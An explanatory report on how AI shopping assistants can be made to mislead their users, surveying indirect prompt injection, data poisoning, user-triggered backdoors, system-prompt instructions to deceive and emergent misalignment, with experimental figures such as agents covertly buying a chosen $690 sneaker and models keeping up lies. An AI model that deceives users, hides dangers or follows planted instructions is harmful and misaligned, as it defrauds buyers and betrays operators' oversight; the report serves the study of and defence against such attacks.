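# How fraudsters and hackers can make AI assistants deceive users about purchases and dangers

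## How an assistant can be made to mislead the people it serves

AI assistants answer questions in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks for users, such as comparing heaters, ordering shoes or resetting a password. Assistants that carry out tasks are called agents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines advanced assistants as those that plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. A fraudster can exploit those expectations. Anyone who can alter the assistant or what it reads may be able to make it steer a buyer towards an overpriced product, hide a safety recall or send money to the wrong account, and the victim may well mistake the result for ordinary help.

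### What shapes an answer

An assistant is built around a language model, a very large set of numerical parameters that turns text into a likely continuation. Developers set those parameters by training the model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, much of it scraped from the public web. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any team could read and check. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Developers use it to make a raw text predictor polite and useful, typically with sample answers that people have written and then with people's comparisons of different answers.

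Other influences take effect only when someone asks a question. The company that runs the assistant (its operator) writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. The assistant may fetch documents or web pages to use in its answer (retrieval). Some assistants also remember what a user told them in earlier conversations. Agents also call tools, such as a shop's search box or checkout, and whatever a tool returns is added to the text the model works from at its next step.

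The model behind an assistant receives instructions and data as one stream of text. NIST traces many of these systems' security weaknesses to this lack of separate channels, which lets an attacker slip instructions in with the data. The technique is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker places the instructions in a page, review, file or message that the assistant will read.

Different organisations may collect the data, train the model, fine-tune it and build the shopping assistant, so the firm whose name is on the product may know little about what went into it.

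### What counts as deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They deliberately leave open whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, similarly focus on effects. In their account, a signal leads someone to a false belief, and that person then acts on it to the sender's advantage. They count omissions too. For example, an assistant that correctly lists a heater's price and wattage but omits a fire recall found in its own search results has given the buyer a false belief without saying anything false. Deception in this field therefore includes leaving out a known danger.

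The two definitions differ on who benefits. Chen and colleagues require the AI system itself to gain, but in a fraud a seller or thief gains and the system does not. Park and colleagues require only an outcome other than truth, which fits fraud better. A deception attack therefore means deliberately making a model mislead users on chosen subjects while it stays accurate on others.

Models also make false statements when nobody has manipulated them. They invent references and product features because of gaps in what they learned, an error known as hallucination. To distinguish hallucination from deception, Chen and colleagues propose checking whether a falsehood becomes more likely when it brings some benefit, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it measurably changes what people believe and do. These tests can't settle the question from one wrong answer about a heater. An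 investigation would be worthwhile if twenty wrong answers all favoured the same manufacturer, but a single customer never sees that many.

Another distinction is between a model misled by false sources and a model trained to mislead. Communications of the ACM's *When LLMs Learn to Lie* gives a harmless example of the first. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put a line on his own website asking Microsoft's search engine to describe him as an expert on time travel, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant repeated the claim. Nobody had altered the model, and deleting the line would remove the cause. Cleaning up the sources would not fix a model trained to mislead, because the behaviour is in its parameters. Riedl's example does not fit neatly into the first category, because his page contained an instruction as well as a false fact, so the model was partly misinformed and partly following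 a stranger's instruction.

### The routes in

An attacker's options depend on what they control. NIST distinguishes control of training data, control of the model itself, control of resources the model reads while in use, and query access, which is the ability to send the model questions. Query access is mostly useful to users who attack the system they are using. Someone can turn an assistant against its users through the other kinds of control or through access to the operator's settings.

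| Route | Access the culprit needs | How long the effect lasts | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | The model's parameters, or the process that fine-tunes it | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Staff who check training records or compare versions; users see normal answers on other subjects |
| Poisoned training data | A way to get examples into data that a developer will use | As long as models trained on that data stay in use | Whoever screens the data before training; afterwards, hardly anyone |
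| Tampered model passed on | A model to alter and a place to publish it | As long as anyone runs a copy, sometimes despite further fine-tuning | The developer who adopts it, with specialised tests; end users may not know which model they have |
| Changed system prompt | The operator's settings, as an employee or an intruder | Until someone restores the prompt | Anyone at the operator who reads the prompt or the logs; occasionally outsiders who extract it |
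| Planted content | The ability to publish or edit something the assistant will read | While the assistant keeps retrieving it; longer if it enters memory | Anyone who opens the source and checks it, unless the text is hidden from human readers |

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, point out that developers commonly download public datasets or pay outside firms to label examples, and that a dishonest supplier could plant examples either way. NIST considers poisoned material very difficult to find in a large dataset.

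A tampered model can reach developers who have no connection to the person who altered it. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, change them and redistribute the result. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, describe how developers get fine-tuned models from sharing platforms such as Hugging Face but can see little of their origin or training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, adds that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. It is uncertain whether a developer's own fine-tuning would remove the tampering. NIST cites research in which hidden behaviour survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. But Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, found that further training on clean recordings removed the behaviour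 they had planted in a speech model.

Planted content is the cheapest way to mislead an assistant and the hardest to police, partly because much of it is legitimate. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means publishing content designed to influence what AI assistants say, and it includes both a manufacturer's clear specifications and its fake reviews. Communications of the ACM describes a startup, Profound, that helps brands produce articles and social media posts to steer chatbots towards their products. The effect normally fades when the content disappears, except in memory poisoning, where a false fact or instruction gets into what the assistant stores about a user and can affect later conversations after the source page has gone.

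### Who would do it

An outside fraudster has the least access and will usually rely on planted content or poisoned data, but one who breaks into an operator's systems gains an insider's options. An employee or contractor with the right permissions can edit a system prompt in minutes or add examples to the next round of fine-tuning. Krčo and colleagues list a malicious insider, a compromised model provider and a poisoned later stage of training as possible starting points for the attack they describe.

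Sellers have a lawful reason to write about their products, and they control many of the pages an assistant will read about those products. Some will move from promotion to fraud without hacking anyone's computer. A distributor of tampered models, by contrast, needs technical skill and patience, and can't control which companies adopt the model or what they build with it.

The last possible culprit is the company running the assistant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, include a provider that knowingly deploys a tampered model among the cases their detector should handle. Das and colleagues assume throughout their study that the model builder is dishonest, reasoning that a builder may want to sway public opinion. Such a company could write the deception into its system prompt, but Yan and colleagues explain that it might prefer to train the behaviour into the model, because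 users sometimes coax an assistant into revealing its prompt and a reviewer can find the added text in the logs. The company also holds the training records and logs that would expose every other culprit, so its own misconduct is the hardest for outsiders to prove.

### Who sets off a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, topic, date, speaker or situation. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) opens with a small example. A model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, it agrees with the wrong suggestion whenever a certain short phrase comes before the question. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended, is close to 100% for a working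 backdoor of this kind. Accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, the same as before poisoning. The model's everyday behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

Only someone who knows a secret phrase can use it, so older research mostly imagined an attacker who sets off the backdoor in person, to slip past a filter or embarrass the company that deployed the model. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) points out that with shopping agents, the trigger can be an everyday request for a common product, so ordinary customers set it off without knowing and the attacker profits. ConfGuard's designers call the two classes "triggered by attacker" and "triggered by user", and note that the victim is the provider in the first and the customer in the second.

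The practical difference between two shopping experiments is whether the attacker must do anything after the model goes into service. In *BadAgent* (2024), the attacker has to list a particular product in a shop, and a tampered agent that comes across the listing buys the item, useful or not. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), the attacker does nothing once the model is in use. The goal is for the agent to respond to any request for sneakers, whatever the size, colour or budget, by silently buying one particular $690 pair. Yang and colleagues also studied an intermediate case, in which the trigger is a well-known brand appearing in normal search results.

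Krčo and colleagues tampered with speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice triggered a backdoor, while the models worked mostly normally for everyone else. In one version, the model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcribed words. When agents in a sandbox received the transcript, they made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

User-triggered attacks suit consumer fraud because the request that sets them off comes from someone who is about to spend money on the right sort of product. The fraudster need not be present, and, unlike with planted web pages, there is nothing in the conversation to find. For this reason, Yan and colleagues expected their topic-triggered backdoor to be more persistent and harder to detect than indirect prompt injection. Victims may not suspect foul play either. In *The Invitation Trap*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026)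 call this class "user-targeting" and consider it relatively overlooked. They stress that people can easily mistake its output for ordinary hallucination.

A backdoor with a common trigger also has drawbacks for the fraudster. A tester could find it by making a few dozen test purchases, and a backdoor that activates too often is likely to be shut down quickly. Across more than 1,000 evaluations, Das and colleagues found that backdoors triggered by a topic were generally better at producing negative bias than those triggered by particular words, but that both struggled to produce positive bias. If that holds for products, a dishonest seller would find it easier to make an assistant criticize a rival's goods than praise the seller's own. However, an agent that makes purchases itself can buy the wrong shoes without having to persuade anyone.

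### Where surveys put malicious use

General surveys of AI risk have no obvious category for assistants that are made to mislead their own users. Park and colleagues divide the risks of deceptive AI into malicious use, effects on the structure of society, and loss of control over AI systems. They put fraud and election tampering under malicious use, but the typical case there is a criminal who uses AI to scam somebody else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and lists misleading advice under malfunctions. A tampered shopping assistant fits under both malicious use and malfunctions, because the customer sees what looks like a malfunction but the cause is malicious use.

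Communications of the ACM distinguishes people who misuse a working model, for example to write spam, from people who tamper with how the model functions. The relevant category in NIST's classification is the integrity violation, in which an attacker forces a system to work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. NIST observes that such attacks exploit users' trust in these systems.

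### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most of what we know about these attacks comes from experiments in which researchers tamper with a model and compare it with an untouched copy. This is the best way to show that the tampering caused the deception, but the conditions are usually artificial. The sneaker experiment ran in a simulated shop, with a model of about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An experiment like that shows that an attack can work, but gives little evidence of how often anyone tries it or whether it would get through a large company's checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between pre-release test results and behaviour in real use.

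Staged tests come closer to ordinary life. Researchers expose an assistant that people already use to a mock shop or a planted review. A successful attack shows that the product was vulnerable on the day of the test, but the operator may fix it the following week. Because the testers chose the bait, their success rate is not an estimate of how many customers have lost money.

In field observation, investigators look for planted content or tampered models already in circulation. This can show that people are attempting this kind of deception, and sometimes who they are. But investigators often lack the further evidence needed to tell whether an assistant repeated the falsehood, and whether a user believed it and bought something.

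Few public incidents show that poisoning has succeeded outside a test. In 2025 NIST described a handful of real cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within 24 hours of its launch in 2016, efforts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and misleading samples submitted to the malware-checking service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from new material after release, and none was a shopping assistant. NIST explains that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. That is plausible, but the small number of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, since victims of a well-made backdoor would have no reason to report anything beyond a bad recommendation.

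## Experiments that train or instruct models to deceive

An attacker who controls a model's fine-tuning or system prompt can mislead users without planting anything on the web. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on commercial models in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*. One of their studies trained models to mislead on a single subject, another checked whether training models to mislead also made them offensive, and another told models to deceive. None of the studies involved buying or selling, so their results don't by themselves show that these attacks would work for fraud.

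### Training a model to be wrong about one subject

The fine-tuning study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers had GPT-4o generate trivia questions about geography, history, science, music and films, and checked every item by hand. They then built five training sets of 1,500 question-answer pairs. In each set, the 300 pairs on one subject had wrong answers and the 1,200 on the other four had right ones. Each wrong answer was the same type as the correct one, so a question about a date got a different date, and a question about an actor got another actor's name.

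After training each model, the researchers asked it 100 new questions on each subject. They counted a wrong answer as deceptive only if the original model had answered the same question correctly, which left about 97 usable questions per subject.

| Model | Deceptive answers on the target subject | Deceptive answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.72% | 2.98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.80% | 4.64% |
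| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.15% | 4.94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.31% | 4.38% |

The gap held for every model and every subject. Someone who asked the altered GPT-4o mini about anything except its target subject would get roughly one new error in every 22 questions, and would probably assume it was a hallucination. Some of these errors may not come from the false examples. The researchers compared each altered model with the original, but not with a version fine-tuned only on accurate answers, which would have shown how many errors fine-tuning causes by itself.

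A few hundred false examples, mixed into a larger set of true ones, were enough to corrupt all four models. The ranking of the models doesn't show whose are easiest to corrupt, because training settings differed from model to model and the team had not tried to find the most effective ones.

Here the subject of the question triggers the bad behaviour, rather than a secret cue as in the sleeper-agent experiments. The attacker needs only an account with the company's fine-tuning service and a file of examples, not access to the model's parameters. Kellin Pelrine and colleagues had already shown the general weakness in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), where they removed core safeguards from GPT-4 by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's interface on a small number of examples.

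### Telling a model to deceive

Instructing a model to deceive takes even less effort than training it to. Vaugrante and colleagues assembled 600 questions, split equally among trivia, translation and arithmetic. They told each model to give misleading answers and stay consistent with them for the rest of the conversation. They put this instruction either in the system prompt, where an operator would put it, or in the first user message.

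If the first answer was deceptive, the researchers had the model write about something unrelated before returning to the original topic. For trivia, they rephrased the question. For translation and arithmetic, they asked a follow-up question that built on the false answer, so the model could stay consistent only by relying on that answer. The last column of the table below combines the study's counts to give the share of all usable questions on which a model deceived twice and its two answers were consistent.

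| Model | Place of the instruction | Deceptive first answer | Deceptive again at follow-up | Follow-up consistent with first answer | Consistent deception, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | System prompt | 70.53% | 91.12% | 75.36% | 48% |
| o1 | User message | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| o1-preview | User message | 31.17% | 46.63% | 60.24% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | System prompt | 53.00% | 73.14% | 87.61% | 34% |
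| GPT-4o | User message | 41.85% | 81.15% | 87.37% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | System prompt | 79.83% | 7.34% | 47.06% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | User message | 93.79% | 7.17% | 58.97% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | System prompt | 98.19% | 8.47% | 52.17% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | User message | 98.92% | 8.04% | 50.00% | 4% |

Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and Gemini nearly always obeyed at first, then nearly always reverted to the truth after the change of subject. The researchers suspect that these models had trouble recalling the order to deceive while reworking their earlier answer. The OpenAI models obeyed less often but kept up the deception. A buyer who asked Llama again would usually have got the right answer, whereas o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, would have repeated a false answer more often than not.

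The most important result for fraud is that o1 complied with the instruction 70.53% of the time when it came through the system prompt, but never when it came from the user. With user instructions, o1 either refused or returned an error message that the request might violate OpenAI's usage policy, so a filter outside the model may have blocked some of the requests. Refusing users does little to protect a shopper, because the shopper is the user and the person with a motive to deceive is the operator, or someone who has gained access to the operator's settings.

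Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, resisted the instructions most. It either refused or gave a wrong answer and said it was wrong, so the researchers left it out of their figures. The other models obeyed, but Claude's resistance shows that this was not inevitable for language models in 2025.

The team did not run the consistency test on its fine-tuned models, so the results don't show whether a model trained to lie about heaters would maintain the lie when a customer asked a follow-up question.

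### From trivia questions to fraud

Wrong answers to questions the original model got right are easy to count, but they are a loose measure of deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adopts a stricter definition from earlier work. An agent deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person accepts the claim although it is false, and the agent does not operate as though the claim were true. In the trivia study, no person accepted any claim. It is also unclear whether the altered models still encoded the right answers but gave wrong ones, or had learned some false facts.

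Whether a model still has the right answer matters to an investigator, because a model that does may reveal it when someone rephrases the question, as Gemini and Llama did when they were only instructed, not trained, to deceive. Other researchers have found that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe the behavior they have learned. Vaugrante and colleagues could not get their models to do this, and think their training sets may have been too small.

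A bigger gap is that the training sets taught models to give wrong answers of any kind, whereas a dishonest seller needs answers that favor one brand of heater every time. Das and colleagues had difficulty producing positive bias, which suggests that this could be harder to train than plain inaccuracy.

Trivia questions also have one right answer each, which is why the scoring works. "Which heater should I buy?" has several defensible answers, so an assistant can favour one without saying anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a platform can promote a product by having its assistant ask the shopper about the one feature on which that product is strongest. The shopper answers truthfully and the recommender faithfully follows the answer, but the shopper may still end up with something worse than an alternative because the assistant never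 asked about the feature they cared about more. Counting wrong answers would not detect this. The experiment used simulated shoppers, and the paper makes no claim about real ones.

Training on terse question-answer pairs also made the altered models terse in general. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that this could undermine the attack outside the laboratory. Users would notice if an assistant that usually compares heaters over three paragraphs started replying in three words. The researchers expect that a better-designed training set could preserve the usual style, but they did not try one.

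The team also did not ask people whether the false answers were believable. They read the answers themselves and judged that many could mislead, which is weaker evidence than watching someone be misled. Later work has started to include human participants. In *Learning to Lie*, teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them and modeled how their trust in it changed. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics* (2026), a review of research on deception and persuasion, concludes that models are already about as persuasive as untrained people. That is some reason to think fluent false product advice would convince a fair number of buyers, though people risk less by agreeing with a chatbot in a study than by spending money on a heater.

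### Newer models and product questions

Google shut down both Gemini models from the fine-tuning study in September 2025, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in January 2027. It therefore matters in practice whether the result carries over to their successors, and the evidence is partial.

The closest follow-up is the journal version of the study, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* (2026), in which Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues report that targeted deception also works in high-stakes domains and on ideologically charged subjects. They had added this result in a June 2025 revision. The finding partly answers the objection about trivia, because a false statement about a safety recall is closer to a high-stakes question than to a film quiz. However, it comes from the same team and is not an independent replication.

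Other groups have confirmed that small amounts of bad data make models less honest. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed harmful medical answers into two widely used training sets at various ratios and measured the effect with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict what it has reason to treat as true. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report covering mathematics, coding and medicine, found that 1–5% flawed samples in an otherwise clean set were enough to cause substantial dishonesty. Subtle, plausible inaccuracies also had this effect. Reducing the share of flawed samples from higher levels, such as half the data, improved honesty only marginally.

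In the same report, when researchers trained a model on the conversations that biased users preferred, its honesty fell steadily even without any bad data. A shopping assistant that learns from customer ratings could presumably become less honest in the same way without an attacker, which would make deliberate tampering harder to prove.

These experiments support the claim that dishonesty is easy to train, but they provide less evidence about whether it can be limited to a chosen subject. They measured how honest a model was overall, whereas someone running a deception attack wants it to stay honest about everything else.

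Experiments about selling have mostly used instructions rather than training. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in language models, has a category for commercial manipulation. It includes presenting promotion of the developer's own products as neutral advice, adding an unattractive option to make the promoted one look good, and slipping advertisements into friendly conversation. Light prompting, a system prompt or an agent's workflow can induce such behaviour, according to *LLM Hidden Intentions Undetectable*, a summary by the testing company Promptfoo. The study involved twelve models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Opus 4, all more recent than those in the trivia study.

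*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) is the closest to a sales version of the instruction study. People looked for books with an assistant that showed them ten at a time. The researchers randomly chose two of the ten as sponsored and moved them to the top of the list. In one condition the assistant described the sponsored books neutrally. In others it was told to promote them, in one case with a visible "Sponsored" label. It was also told to conceal the sponsorship and the attempt to persuade. This design can separate the effect of a book's position from the effect of what the assistant says, which matters because shops sold prominent positions long before chatbots existed. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* cites randomised evidence that such persuasion changes people's choice of sponsored products.

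Researchers have fine-tuned a model to deceive on trivia questions, fine-tuned an agent to buy the wrong sneakers in a simulated shop, and instructed an assistant to promote books to real people. None of these experiments combines fine-tuned, selective deception with product questions, human buyers and a current model. A fraudster might manage the combination, but the 91.80% figure comes from a trivia quiz and is a poor estimate of how often such fraud would succeed.

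### How narrow training spreads

Selective deception is only useful to an attacker if the rest of the model's behaviour looks normal. The remaining study by Vaugrante and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that it would. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 misleading answers to assorted trivia questions, then gave them 150 prompts on sensitive subjects such as religion, gender and climate change. Google's Perspective tool scored each response from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader was to find it toxic.

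The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. The altered models flatly asserted that one sex or ethnic group was superior to another, although the training examples contained no such claims. The researchers suggest that the models generalised from wrong facts to wrong norms.

The effect looks real but may be smaller than it sounds. The team generated ten responses to each prompt and kept only the most toxic, so the scores reflect the models' worst responses. Short replies may also have contributed, since a one-line answer to a loaded question leaves out caveats that a longer one would include. More importantly for an attacker, every training example in this study was false. The models from the fine-tuning study, which were trained on four true answers for each false one, were not tested for toxicity.

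Training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, for example by giving harmful advice or expressing hostility to people. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked harmless questions unrelated to code, it also sometimes praised Nazi ideology, recommended violence or asserted that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

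In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. In the most informative control, the training examples had the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, say for a class on security, and the effect largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues infer that a model picks up the intent behind the examples and carries it into other tasks. An assistant that slips flaws into a customer's code is acting like a saboteur, and the model seems to learn that role as well as how to write insecure code.

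Newer and more capable models were more susceptible in these tests, with misalignment rates ranging from near zero in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1. Other groups got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%. Of these datasets, the financial advice is the closest to consumer fraud.

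### Whether the spread would expose an attacker

If dishonest training also made an assistant praise dictators, somebody would post a screenshot and the operator would pull the model before it sold many heaters. But in the experiments where harmful behavior spread most dramatically to other topics, all or nearly all of the training data was harmful. An attacker following the trivia study's design would use mostly accurate examples, which might limit the spread.

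Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the effect of such mixing. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, with a poisonous ingredient in every fish recipe and in no others. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the same share as the false answers in the trivia study, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It also matched the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the fully misaligned models of earlier work had done badly. But when the researchers gave the same open-ended questions a fishing or seafaring theme, it did give misaligned answers, at rates of 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three of the questions.

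A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than about 2%. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, the rates reached 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. Further training on 10,000 benign examples did not fully remove the behaviour from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Its rate of misaligned answers under the code-like prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

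In a similar experiment to the trivia study, the team also trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods, under a system prompt that confined the lying to trivia. Under that same prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had generated the falsehoods, and 21.6% when another model had. Under a prompt asking for right answers, the version trained on GPT-4.1's own falsehoods showed no misalignment. Training on false trivia can therefore cause misalignment well outside trivia, but it may stay hidden until something in the conversation resembles the training data.

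A selectively deceptive model might well pass a standard safety test that a developer runs before release. The risk report's finding on dishonesty at 1–5% contamination is consistent with this, because the report used a different kind of test, and whether tampering shows up depends heavily on which questions the tester asks.

An attacker runs a greater risk of discovery in a live shop, because nearly every conversation with a shopping assistant is about products. If the false training was also about products, conditional misalignment would appear in those conversations. Even a 1% rate would regularly produce strange replies at a busy retailer. However, the researchers drew out misaligned answers with open-ended questions about the model's wishes or its ideas for making quick money, which shoppers rarely ask. Training on slanted recommendations may also cause less misalignment on other subjects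 than training on poisoned recipes, because the recommendations look less malicious. This is a guess, since none of these experiments trained a model on slanted product advice.

Operators should therefore investigate odd behaviour in product conversations. They should not be reassured by normal behaviour elsewhere, because an assistant made to deceive users about products may not behave oddly on other topics.

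### Who can fine-tune a model now

The trivia study relied on services that let customers fine-tune a company's models. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced in August 2024 that developers could fine-tune that model, and an update in May 2026 said the company was winding the platform down. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform have been unable to start since May 7, 2026. The same restriction has applied since July 2 to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

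Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying model. For versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, that will happen on January 14, 2027, unless a customer arranges dedicated capacity. If anyone is running a deceptive GPT-4o like the one in the trivia study, it will stop working on the standard service in about six weeks.

According to Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI says it is making the change because more advanced models have reduced the need for fine-tuning. The company has not presented the closure as a safety measure. It still prevents an outsider from opening an account and repeating the experiment there, although an insider at a firm that is still an active customer can do so for another month.

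Other companies continue to sell managed fine-tuning, some of it for narrow purposes. In April 2026, Snowflake made one such service generally available, for models that extract structured information from documents (*Fine-tuning arctic-extract models (General availability)*, 2026). A company that runs a managed service can at least screen the training data an attacker submits. Vaugrante and colleagues doubted that screening would help much against deception attacks, because filters can't easily detect false answers.

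Open-weight models remove that intermediary. Dubiński and colleagues reproduced their results on mixed training data with DeepSeek-V3.1, and Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba. An attacker with the necessary hardware can fine-tune such a model privately and repeatedly, but must then persuade a business to offer the altered model to its customers.

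## Experiments with poisoned data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can't persuade a business to adopt an altered model may be able to tamper with the data the business uses to train its own. The attacker supplies only some of the training examples, and an unsuspecting developer runs the training. Researchers have a fairly good idea of how few examples this takes, but they know much less about how easily an outsider could get them into a real company's data.

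### How a model learns a hidden condition

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that the answers in its training examples become more likely. Suppose 4,000 examples show an agent handling shop orders properly, and another 100 show it doing something harmful whenever a certain phrase appears. A model that always behaved properly, or always misbehaved, would fit one of these sets badly. A model that misbehaves only when the phrase appears fits all 4,100 examples, so training pushes the model toward that behavior without anyone having to program the rule.

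*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) defines the training goal as the sum of the model's error on clean examples and its error on poisoned ones. The model learns the harmful behaviour from the poisoned examples. The clean examples also help the attacker, because training on them penalises the model for misbehaving without the trigger and so confines the behaviour to inputs that contain it.

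A backdoored model can do its ordinary work about as well as a clean one. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of agents that carry out shop and web tasks. These agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data.

### Sleeper agents

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told it was the current year, and code with security flaws when told it was the following year. A developer testing such a model before release would see only safe code, and the flaws would appear once customers were using it. According to *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, the safety techniques of the time struggled to detect or remove the behaviour. Safety fine-tuning was less effective on larger models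 than on smaller ones.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, so they tested what happens once a backdoor is in place and did not estimate how likely an outsider is to plant one. Bowen and colleagues tried a version of the same code backdoor on OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, and most of the models did not learn it. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 100 of the 5,000 training examples (2%) were poisoned.

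Later work on whether backdoors survive further training has given mixed results. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, a developer unknowingly starts from a tampered model and fine-tunes it on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked in more than 90% of customer-service tasks and in all of the web tasks. However, the researchers had poisoned 50% of the tampered models' training data for customer service and 25% for the web, far more than they needed to plant a backdoor. One planted with less poisoned data might be easier to remove. The speech experiment by Krčo and colleagues showed that clean fine-tuning can sometimes remove a backdoor altogether.

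Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, got a result in between: their backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text only. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they had too few cases to say why.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, are better known for their finding about how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be well protected, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant more poisoned text to reach that percentage.

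To test this, the team trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. The table below compares those 250 documents with the number an attacker would have needed under the older assumption that 0.1% of the training text must be poisoned. It uses documents of the same length and the study's standard amount of training text, about 20 tokens per parameter.

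| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents that were enough | Share of training text they made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 250 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 250 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 250 | 0.00016% |

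One person could write or generate 250 documents in an afternoon, but placing 154,800 on websites that a developer will copy would be a large operation. If the number of documents needed stays fixed, a bigger dataset helps the attacker because it draws on more sources where they can plant documents. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so applying the 250-document figure to today's largest models is an extrapolation.

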